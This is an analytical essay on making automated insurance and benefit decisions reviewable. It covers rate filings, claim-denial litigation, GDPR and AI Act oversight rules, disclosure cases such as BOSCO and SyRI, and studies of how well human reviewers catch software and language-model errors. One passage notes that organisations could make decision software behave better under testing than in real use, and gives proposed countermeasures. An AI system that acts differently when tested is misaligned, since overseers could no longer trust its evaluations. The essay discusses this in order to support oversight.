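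A rate filing would help her find the mistake. In most American states, car insurers have to give the insurance department their base rates, tables of factors and rules for combining them, and the public can read many of these filings online. Suppose the filed table gives 1.5 for two accidents and 1.1 for one. A driver who has had one accident can calculate her premium and get $594. But the filing doesn't show how many accidents the insurer counted for her. A database may list her brother's accident under her name, or the software may use a table that differs from the filed one. She could tell these errors apart if her bill showed the four lines above and the fact used for each.

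Multiplying the factors also makes the premium easier to explain honestly. Raising a factor from 1.1 to 1.5 increases the premium by 36% for every driver, whatever her district or mileage. The insurer can state exactly how much a second accident raises the premium, without the choices that made the fraud score so hard to explain.

This doesn't work when a factor depends on a scoring model. The filing might list a factor of 1.5 for credit-based scores below 600, while the supplier that owns the scoring formula keeps it confidential. State regulators can often see more than the public. In 2020 their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, published guidance on examining such models. It suggested that examiners ask where the data came from, why the insurer chose each variable, how the model performed on data it wasn't trained on, and how much customers' premiums would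 change. In 2023 the association issued a model bulletin on AI, which many states have since adopted. Insurers should expect similar questions about the AI they use in claims and pricing, including systems bought from suppliers.

An examination like this could show that the factor of 1.5 has no support in the insurer's claims data, which no driver could discover from her own bill. But it is very unlikely to reveal that one driver's record contains her brother's accident. Insurers would therefore need to give regulators access to the model and show customers each line of their own calculation. Similarly, for claims, they could file a list like PxDx with the regulator, along with the medical evidence for it.

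What an insurer has filed may also matter in court. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth's members overpaid, because their premiums were supposed to buy decisions by medical staff. They want the company's complete bids to CMS, which they say contain the inputs and calculations behind each plan's premium. Elkins has allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to second-guess a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs cite a case in which the doctrine didn't protect an insurer that had never disclosed the disputed practice to the agency. If the court follows that case, omissions from the bids could weaken UnitedHealth's defence. But a bid covers a whole plan, so even a complete one would not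 show how anyone decided Lokken's claim.

### The insurers' objections

Cost is the most concrete objection. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which involves a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would let it refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 for each refusal, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

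With a good record, a review might cost much less than that. If a doctor costs $200 an hour and needs five minutes to compare the line from the list with the relevant page of the file, the review costs about $17 a claim, which leaves most of the $135. At that rate, reviewing Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have cost $5 million and taken 25,000 hours instead of 100, which is two months' full-time work for about 78 doctors. Insurers would probably pass some of this cost on in higher premiums. But if an insurer doesn't think a claim is worth five minutes of a doctor's time, it can pay the claim without a review, as Cigna used to.

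Insurers also point to volume. Knight puts the number of health insurance claims in the United States at more than 5 billion a year and calls it unrealistic for people to decide every one. Few critics ask for that. Software can approve most claims and store its own record of each, and the doctors need to read only the medical refusals. (Whether they have time to read them properly is a problem for reviewers everywhere, not just at insurers.)

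UnitedHealth made a similar argument about disclosure, saying its searches had produced 37,749 documents to review and naming everyone involved in ending coverage would mean identifying thousands of employees. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company later asked for more time, partly because some of the records went back nearly nine years. Elkins granted the extension. She also limited the names to those who had worked on the cases of 300 patients, a compromise that would suit auditors too. A record made on the day of each decision would have avoided some of this searching, though lawyers would still have wanted the emails.

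The objection about proprietary criteria is weaker for coverage rules than for models. Anyone can read Medicare's rule about daily therapy, and a row with "four sessions; five required" reveals nothing valuable about the software. UnitedHealth also warned that wider disclosure could expose the health information of people outside the case, but a patient's own record contains nobody else's. The weights of a pricing model are more sensitive, and a regulator can examine them without publishing them. (How far the law protects trade secrets, in Europe and elsewhere, is a separate question.)

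A list like PxDx is a harder case, because some doctors who could read it would surely pick whichever diagnosis gets the test paid for. But Medicare's regional contractors already publish the diagnoses for which they will pay for a vitamin D test. Secrecy also mostly hurts honest doctors who happen to choose a vague code, since dishonest doctors can learn by trial and error which codes get paid.

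Insurers also have a financial reason for reluctance, which they are less likely to mention. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. According to a 2023 congressional committee letter reported by ProPublica, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80% of those appeals. If an insurer refuses 100 claims for a $350 test, five people appeal and four win, it keeps $33,600. If 20 appeal and 16 win, it keeps $29,400. A refusal letter that showed exactly where the claim failed to match the list would probably lead more people to appeal, so an insurer that sent one voluntarily would lose money.

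## What does the law let reviewers, claimants and courts see?

An insurer that would lose money by explaining its refusals is unlikely to explain them unless a law requires it. European data protection law gives reviewers some insight into the software and gives claimants an explanation of the result, but seldom gives either the derivation. Americans who claim benefits rely more on the Constitution and the principle that courts judge an agency by its stated reasons.

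### What reviewers may see

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. When a law authorises it, as with many decisions about welfare benefits, that law must also set the safeguards. The restriction doesn't apply when a human reviewer has a meaningful part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer. Regulators have therefore had to work out what counts as "meaningful".

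The basic standard, set by guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, is that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who signs the $214 award without opening the file would not meet it. A caseworker who recalculates the award from the payment slip probably would, even though she never sees how the software reached its figure.

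The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, goes further in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation version of its guidance. It argues that review means less when someone checks only the output, especially if it isn't clear how the software arrived at it. It also wants reviewers to understand in general terms how an algorithm reaches its results, because a reviewer who doesn't would have to redo the whole assessment. One of its examples is software that flags suspected fraud because a misplaced comma made an amount look enormous. A person would quickly recognise the typing error, but only if the screen shows the amount as well as the flag.

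The authority issued the guidance after the consultation, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The guidance consists of examples and questions for organisations to work through, so a reviewer can't use it to demand access.

Software that only selects cases for a check gets more lenient treatment. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch public bodies need no specific law for such software if they first investigate and address the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case. Much therefore depends on the official who assesses the case. The Belastingdienst, the tax authority behind the childcare benefit scores, has acknowledged in a policy response that the regulator raised concerns that people did not always review its selections meaningfully, or that the tax authority could not yet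 show that they had.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened it by replacing Article 22 from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The safeguards still apply only where no person has been meaningfully involved, and the regulator, the ICO, has drafted criteria for judging that. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, have the discretion to alter it, consider the data behind it, and have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some people's decisions unreviewed. In the ICO's example, a hiring manager who weighs up one candidate's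 answers but rejects another with a click because of a low score has been meaningfully involved only in the first candidate's decision.

A person who has received a fully automated decision can ask for a human to review it. The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends giving that reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, but its list of what the reviewer should understand no longer includes the system's logic. The omission may be a drafting accident, and an unfortunate one, because a reviewer who handles complaints is well placed to notice a fault in the logic.

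The same draft recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors it took into account at each, which is close to a derivation record. The trail is meant to help the organisation account for its decisions and help people challenge them, but the draft doesn't say that the reviewer must read it. These recommendations are not final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance will inform a statutory code, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still refers to guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

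The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build the software too. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing the systems can understand what they can and can't do, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and those used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

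High-risk systems will also have to log events automatically, and organisations will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs are mainly for tracing risks and malfunctions, so they need not contain the steps behind one family's award. If a tribunal takes more than six months to hear the family's appeal, the organisation may already have deleted the logs.

| Rules | An explanation for the reviewer? | Competence? | Authority? | The derivation? |
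|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the EU guidelines | Not expressly | Yes | Yes | No, only "all relevant data" |
| Dutch guidance | Recommended, for example the factors behind a risk score | Yes, including a general grasp of the algorithm | Yes | Partly: the inputs and factors |
| UK Act, with the ICO's draft guidance | Not expressly | Yes, including the system's logic | Yes | Partly: the data used, with an audit trail recommended |
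| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The reviewer must be able to interpret the output | Yes | Yes | No, although the system must keep logs |

Simple rule engines may fall outside much of this law. The AI Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The ICO's draft says that when software mechanically applies a rule, the decision belongs to the person who set the rule, as when a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others. An agency could argue that software calculating $214 from a published formula is also just applying a rule. That argument might fail, because the ICO lists the refusal of a benefit among decisions with legal effects. If it succeeded, these laws would help reviewers least with the systems whose derivations are easiest to show.

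### What claimants may see

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile operator in Austria had refused a woman, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It did so because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, which showed that her credit was very good.

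An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK needed much more:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different people get the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The list comes close to a full derivation record, with other people's results for comparison. The Court of Justice did not adopt it. The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and easily understood form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. But the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

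The formula −2.0 + 2.4 + 0.5 would therefore not be a sufficient answer for the woman whose fraud score was 0.71. It might be sufficient to tell her, "We would not have flagged your claim if you had missed two appointments instead of three."

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. CK's case shows why this is needed, since the refusal made no sense if her credit was as good as the company said. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from the one she was given, the company had to explain the difference.

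But the Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify that the explanation is true, and the answer was less favourable to her. She can check her own personal data under a separate part of the right of access. For the rest, she mostly has to rely on a regulator or court. A false explanation that happened to agree with the result would have given her much less reason to complain. The judgment doesn't prevent a national court from ordering disclosure of a formula as well as an explanation, so reading it as a ruling against access to the derivation overstates it.

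A larger gap is that this right covers only decisions that count as fully automated. If an agency adds meaningful human review, the right no longer applies, and the claimant may learn less about the software. The Court had narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that officials nearly always follow, though an agency would reply that a flag leads only to a check.

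Article 86 of the AI Act narrows the gap further. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision about her, and of the main elements of the decision, even when a human made it. If an official saw a risk score before refusing a benefit, the agency would have to explain what the score contributed to the refusal. That would be useful, but the agency would still choose what to describe.

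In Britain, organisations have to tell people about each fully automated decision they make about them. Under the ICO's draft, they have to explain the particular decision, and a general description of the system in a privacy notice would not be enough. A person refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation has to act on a challenge within a month, or three months if it is complex.

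American benefit claimants have had a right to reasons for much longer. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop people's welfare payments without first giving them notice of the reasons and a hearing. Recipients had to be able to challenge the evidence against them, and the official deciding the case had to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. The case did not concern software, but a claimant can't challenge a secret formula, and an official who doesn't know how the formula works can hardly state the reasons for its result. This is why disabled residents of Idaho could challenge their care budgets under the Constitution.

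The right is narrower than *Goldberg* alone suggests. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Judges now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the probable value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government. An advocate could use this test to argue for a derivation record, which costs little to store and would expose some errors that a hearing without it would miss. The constitutional right applies to government bodies, so it doesn't help most people in disputes with private insurers, whose duties come mainly from statutes and contracts.

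### Why courts examine the reasons

When a US court reviews an agency's decision, it usually has to consider whether the agency's own reasons support the result, as well as whether the law permits it. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its stock during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange it on the same terms as other shareholders. The SEC relied on what it took to be established principles about people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court decided that those principles did not support the order, and it would not uphold the order on a ground the SEC had not used, even a better one. The SEC then reconsidered, reached the same result for different reasons, and won in 1947.

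The argument for this, even though it can look like a waste of four years, is that lawmakers gave the decision to the agency, and a judge who supplies a new reason is deciding in the agency's place. The agency also has to apply the same reasons in the next case.

Canada's Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Vavilov* (2019), after an official cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian agents. Where the law requires reasons, a court checks whether those reasons justify the decision given the facts and the law. It isn't enough that someone could have justified the result in another way.

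A court following this approach could object to the use of last year's deduction for the household whose two errors cancelled out, even though $214 was correct. It might well leave the award alone, since correcting the errors would change nothing for that family. But the judge would have to know about the deduction, and a letter listing the right figures would hide it. *Chenery* was supposed to stop agencies from defending decisions with reasons they invented afterwards, and software can now produce such reasons automatically, before anyone complains.

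An agency could object that officials' stated reasons don't always match their real ones either, and that courts generally accept this. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court discouraged lawyers from questioning officials about how they reached their decisions. The comparison is limited, because the Court was protecting the independence of people who have to exercise judgment, which replaying a calculation doesn't threaten.

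### Do claimants with evidence win more often?

In the 168 disputes that Stewart collected, claimants with some evidence about the algorithm succeeded in 93% of resolved disputes, compared with 9% for those without such evidence. The 9% is one success in 11 disputes, so chance could have affected it considerably, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from near zero to about 41%. Another 17 disputes without such evidence were still going on. Stewart's tables are also slightly inconsistent, and some list 13 resolved disputes without such evidence instead of 11.

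The individual cases are a bigger problem than their small number. Uber and Lyft drivers who challenged the deactivation of their accounts are counted among those who lost without access, but according to Stewart's notes, arbitration clauses blocked them, and more evidence about the algorithm would not have changed that. The one success came in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants after a public outcry. So at least three of the 11 results had little to do with what the claimants could prove.

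Stewart's rule for borderline cases also helps to produce the pattern. Stewart recorded partial access if claimants could make a specific, testable allegation, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if the allegation stayed general. Specific allegations are usually stronger, so the access rating partly reflects the strength of the case. When Stewart re-coded 50 disputes two weeks later, 47 got the same rating for access, but this doesn't show that a second person would have agreed with the ratings. Stewart's text also contradicts the list of cases about a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates, which the text cites as a failure despite access and the list records as having no access.

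Selection, which Stewart discusses at length, also complicates the comparison. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, and claimants who get access and find nothing may give up before anyone records a loss. Government agencies, which can choose their targets, had access in every resolved case they brought. A somewhat fairer comparison uses only claimants with private lawyers or no lawyer. Of these, 17 of the 23 with access succeeded, compared with 1 of the 9 without it. The gap is still wide, but the group without access is small.

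Stewart's better argument, which doesn't depend on the percentages, is that a court should reject a weak claim because the evidence fails to support it. At present some claims fail because the other side holds the evidence, and nobody finds out whether they were weak.

### Opening the code to everyone

A claimant can usually ask only about her own case, but freedom-of-information law sometimes lets outsiders examine the software itself. In Spain, for example, electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check which customers qualify for a discount. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code.

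Civio found errors without the source code. The foundation had built its own online tool to help people work out whether they qualified for the discount, so it knew the rules well and could compare them with the government's description of BOSCO. It concluded that the program was refusing the discount to some people who were entitled to it. A rule engine's specification gives a partial view of the derivation, because it shows how the program is supposed to treat each kind of applicant. If the specification departs from the law, a reader can find the error by comparing the two.

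The specification would not reveal a programmer's mistake in following it. If it gave the correct income limit but the programmer typed a different one, only the code or a well-chosen test would expose the difference. This is a reason to want the code as well as the specification, and Civio went to court for it. Two courts sided with the government, which had objected on intellectual property and security grounds. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio access to the source code. The judges connected this access with the public's ability to check how authorities use software to decide people's rights.

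BOSCO was a fairly easy case for disclosure because its eligibility rules are already public, and the obvious way to use the code to get the discount is to meet those rules. The judgment would be harder to apply to a fraud model the government had bought from a supplier. A family that BOSCO had refused would still need to see the income and household size the program held for them, because the code doesn't contain that data.

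### What secrecy protects

In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that claims a trade secret has to hand the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the claimant gets. The Court also ruled that a country can't settle the question in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The same procedure protects other people's privacy, because a judge could look at the year of scores that the expert wanted without giving CK her neighbours' credit records.

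Security is a better reason to withhold passwords and network details than to withhold the rule for a deduction. An agency can remove passwords and network details before publishing the rest. If publishing the code would expose a weakness that endangers the system, secrecy protects the system only until someone finds that weakness another way, though an agency may reasonably want time to fix it before publishing.

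The strongest objection to disclosure is that people who know how the software selects cases can avoid selection. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions makes this argument about a model that helps it choose which claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check for fraud. The department's fairness analysis showed that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the department withheld details, such as which age groups fared worse, so that fraudsters could not use them.

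An ordinary claimant can't change her age to avoid a check, but a gang using stolen identities could choose ones of the right age. The department's reason for not publishing the details therefore isn't absurd, but it is a poor reason for withholding them from a court, a regulator or an independent expert, who wouldn't use them to file false claims.

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data from many agencies to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The government kept its risk model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour. Campaigners suspected that SyRI used sophisticated data mining, which the government denied. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague said it could not tell who was right, because the government had not given it the means to check. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because nobody could verify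 how the system worked.

Counterfactual tests are a compromise. Stewart would give people 30 days after an adverse decision to request up to 50 tests on the version of the system that made the decision. If the organisation hasn't kept that version, the presumption would favour the claimant.

The limit of 50 tests would protect a large model better than a small one. Suppose a fact can take about 1,000 values and the claimant wants to find the value at which the result changes. If each test halves the range, she needs ten tests (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so 50 tests would find the cut-offs for five facts. Many selection rules have no more than five facts that matter. For fraud models, this strengthens the case for Stewart's licensed representatives. Organisations could also cheat by making the software behave better during tests than in real use, as some carmakers did with emissions. To address this, Stewart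 proposes unannounced testing by regulators and penalties for treating tests differently from real cases.

Closed hearings and licensed experts can miss errors that only the claimant would recognize, a drawback that arguments about secrecy tend to leave out. An expert can see that the software adds 0.8 for each missed appointment and can judge whether the data support that weight, but only the claimant knows that she was in hospital on the day of one appointment. Her attendance record is her own personal data, so the agency can show her that it counted three missed appointments without revealing the 0.8.

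## What else does a reviewer need for access to make a difference?

A reviewer with a legal right to see the derivation may still lack the time to read it or the power to change the result. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that officials who have the final say usually don't catch the software's mistakes, though policymakers tend to assume they will.

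### The case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other official papers about people overseeing government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and most of the research Green reviews suggests they can't. People defer to software even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. When they overrule it, they often make the result worse. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

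Green also argues that a human reviewer makes bad software look safe and then takes the blame when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy the system were more responsible than the detective.

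Green proposes instead that before an agency starts using software for a decision, it must justify using software at all. The more the decision depends on individual judgment, and the less proven the software is, the smaller the software's role should be. If the agency plans to have people oversee the software, it must test whether they can, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It must publish the results, and the public or an elected body must approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology.

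A trial like this would probably have exposed the fault in Arkansas's care software, since testers would only have needed to include some people with cerebral palsy. But no trial could have revealed that one woman was in hospital on the day of her third missed appointment. At best, a trial could have shown that the software doesn't collect people's reasons for missing appointments, and someone would still have to ask her for hers.

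Green doesn't propose getting rid of reviewers, and concedes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors. Much of the evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, which is plausible for a fraud score of 0.73 but much less so for a ten-line benefit calculation that a caseworker can compare with the payment slips. The critique is therefore strongest where the reviewer has little to check the output against.

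### Noticing an error and correcting it

Even a reviewer who has become suspicious may do little about it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that breaks a language model's answer and its source documents into separate claims, then marks unsupported claims in the answer and source claims it left out. Twenty-six researchers used both this interface and an ordinary one with source citations to edit text written by a model. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but relied on its text about as much.

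The researchers measured reliance by counting the single-character changes between the model's text and the edited version, adjusted for length. This measures error correction crudely, because changing "$1,377" to "$1,277" takes one character. Someone who fixed the only mistake that mattered would score almost the same as someone who fixed nothing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues blame time pressure and mental effort. Participants did find the interface cluttered, but the experiment compared interfaces, not time limits, so it can't confirm that explanation.

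*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured separately whether reviewers noticed errors and whether they revised their own scores. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. They then saw a language model's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the model's scores by at least two points. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the model's correct scores. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1, far better than the 0.2 for people who saw only answers to exam problems, though the tasks were very different. The experts caught bigger errors more often, with a rate of 29% for scores off by two points and 55% for scores off by four.

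The experts revised 21% of their ratings when the model's score was wrong and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues infer that people often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. That is true but less worrying than it sounds, because an expert who has already rated a video 4 has no reason to change her rating when she sees the model wrongly give it 1.

In the experiment, an expert who did nothing kept her own judgment, but when a caseworker does nothing, the software's award usually goes out. If she notices 44 of 100 errors but acts on only half of those, the agency corrects 22. The agency could correct more of the errors she notices by holding any award a reviewer marks as doubtful until someone resolves the doubt.

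### Authority to change the result

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for care that helps older people stay in their homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the priority. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's finding that the law gives assessors no authority to replace either result, even if they judge it clinically inappropriate.

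Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that the government removed the override against expert advice. The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can raise or lower a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. Senator David Pocock asked the department at a Senate hearing what the point of the assessors was, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

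Better access to the derivation would not have solved this problem. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based, so the department could probably produce a clear record of each result. The department published information about the funding algorithm in October 2026, although the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could reproduce results from it. But even with a perfect record, an assessor could not change the tool's result. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* mentions a family who complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. An assessor who agreed with them could not have raised her priority.

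The department says that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. Green's evidence about judges gives this argument some support, since people can use their discretion unfairly. It is also unclear how many overrides would be justified. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, considers many results inappropriate, but his investigation did not test whether they were clinically correct or count how many were wrong.

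The department also cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This also matters for Green's proposal, because a successful trial provides little evidence about a later version of the software or about what happens once staff lose the power to correct it.

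The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials who decide these cases substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. A Senate committee also called for an override at the assessment stage, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government expects to open a review route in January 2027, but only for exceptional circumstances. If the tool regularly gives too little weight to some condition, this route won't cover the people affected, because their circumstances won't be exceptional.

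The agency could keep a wider override power in check by requiring a reason for each override and having a second assessor examine a sample. If 40 assessors give the same reason, the agency has good grounds to examine the rule behind it. The Ombudsman also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. Override reasons would be better evidence because they come from people who see many cases.

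### What it costs to disagree

A reviewer with the authority to overrule the software may still have good reasons not to. In Allegheny County, hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation that the screen marked as mandatory. Green includes supervisor approval and written justification among the safeguards that researchers still need to evaluate. Both can discourage sensible overrides as well as stop careless ones.

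Suppose accepting an award takes one click and rejecting it takes a ten-minute form. A caseworker who has eight minutes per case loses the time for more than one case whenever she disagrees. If her manager measures only how many cases she closes, she will learn to ignore small doubts. The agency could stop counting the form against her quota and ask for equally detailed reasons for a random sample of the outputs she accepts. A manager's target, like naviHealth's for keeping stays close to the forecast, might also penalise disagreement without forbidding it.

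How an agency assigns blame also matters. A caseworker who wrongly overrules the software is personally responsible for the mistake, while one who wrongly accepts its output can say that she followed the system, although this defence didn't work for the Detroit detective. An agency that wants honest disagreement should judge both kinds of mistake by what the reviewer knew at the time.

### Time, and which cases get it

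A reviewer with 60 cases to finish in a 480-minute day has eight minutes for each. If reading the file and the derivation record properly takes 15 minutes, she can finish 32. Reading all 60 would take 900 minutes, so the agency would need nearly two reviewers where it now has one, or it would have to choose which cases get a full reading.

| How she spends the day | 15-minute readings | Shorter checks | Cases nobody reads |
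|---|---|---|---|
| Eight minutes on every case | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Full readings until the time runs out | 32 | 0 | 28 |
| Full readings for some, three minutes for the rest | 25 | 35 | 0 |

These figures leave no time for breaks or for phoning a family to ask about its rent. Ten-minute calls to six families would take another hour, which is enough time for four full readings. The agency can save some reading time by putting suspicious zeros at the top of the record, but it can't shorten a phone call much.

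Choosing cases by risk can hide errors. A risk model learns from the errors that reviewers have found. If those mostly involved irregular wages, it will send reviewers more cases with irregular wages. A family with a steady pension and no rent on file gets a low score, so nobody reads its case closely or finds the error. The next version of the model then has no example of that error to learn from, and the low-risk group appears to have fewer errors than it does.

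An agency might instead run a language model in several set-ups and send reviewers only the cases on which the results differ. Judging by Yorke's figures in *Beyond accuracy*, this would miss just over half of the main set-up's roughly 365 errors. Reviewers would have seen the 24% of questions on which the eight set-ups differed, but not the 191 on which all eight gave the same wrong label. Choosing 24% of the questions at random would have been worse, missing about three-quarters of the errors.

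The safest correction is to reserve some full readings for a random sample. Suppose the reviewer fully reads the 26 cases with the highest risk scores each day and another six chosen at random from the remaining 34. In a month of 20 working days, she samples 120 of the 680 lower-risk cases. If she finds six errors, the estimated error rate in that group is 5%, or about 34 errors, about 28 of them in cases she didn't sample. The estimate is too low if she overlooks errors in the cases she reads. But the agency knows that the lower-risk group contains errors, and the six she found may help improve the model's risk scores.

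### A view formed before the software's answer

The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence may also matter. Green cites research in which people used software better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. In *EduPanel*, experts first scored each video unaided. When they then saw a model score with a planted error, only 17% of their revisions moved towards the wrong score, about 11 of the 312 ratings. When they saw unaltered scores, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. No group saw the model's scores first or rated the videos twice without the model, so the experiment can't show how much the order helped.

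Deciding every case twice would take far too long in a benefits office. It would be quicker for the caseworker to enter only the main facts from the documents, such as income, household size and housing costs, before she sees the software's figures. If she types 1,277 and the software has 1,377, the screen can highlight the difference. For a care plan, she could write down how many hours of care the person seems to need each week. For a fraud score, she could note whether anything in the file justifies a check.

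A reviewer's first view is unreliable if the facts behind it are wrong or missing. One of the videos put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the error, though one admitted not knowing enough to judge. The language model caught it. Likewise, a caseworker whose file omits the rent will reach the wrong award on her own, and may feel more certain when the software agrees.

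### How to test a review process

The most direct test is to plant errors in cases that reviewers believe are real. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the model's scores, then discarded eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. An agency would need similar screening, since a planted error that turns out to be defensible can't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. But screening also makes the test easier than ordinary work. To test whether reviewers catch missing rent, the agency has to use a file that omits the rent and have a colleague ready to play the mother if a reviewer phones.

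The agency should record both whether the reviewer flagged the case and whether she corrected the award, since PaperTrail suggests that people can doubt an output without acting on that doubt. It should also include correct cases to measure false alarms, and stop the planted awards from reaching real people. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 22 of 50 planted errors of one kind, their catch rate is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 58%.

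In a blind second determination, another official decides a sample of real cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. This can uncover errors that nobody thought to plant. The second official must not see the output, because seeing the same output makes people agree more. In *EduPanel*, agreement among experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the model's scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The low starting figure is also a warning that experts can disagree even without seeing a model's output. Two officials should agree about a benefit formula, but two assessors may reasonably disagree about a care plan, so a third has to decide which of them, if either, is right.

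Comparing the two sets of findings also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both officials missed. Suppose the first finds 30 errors in a batch, the second finds 24, and 12 are the same. The second official found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If her 24 are also 40% of all the errors, the batch contains 60. Together they found 42, so about 18 remain. This works only if an error that one official misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Missing rent is hard for both to spot, so the real total is probably higher.

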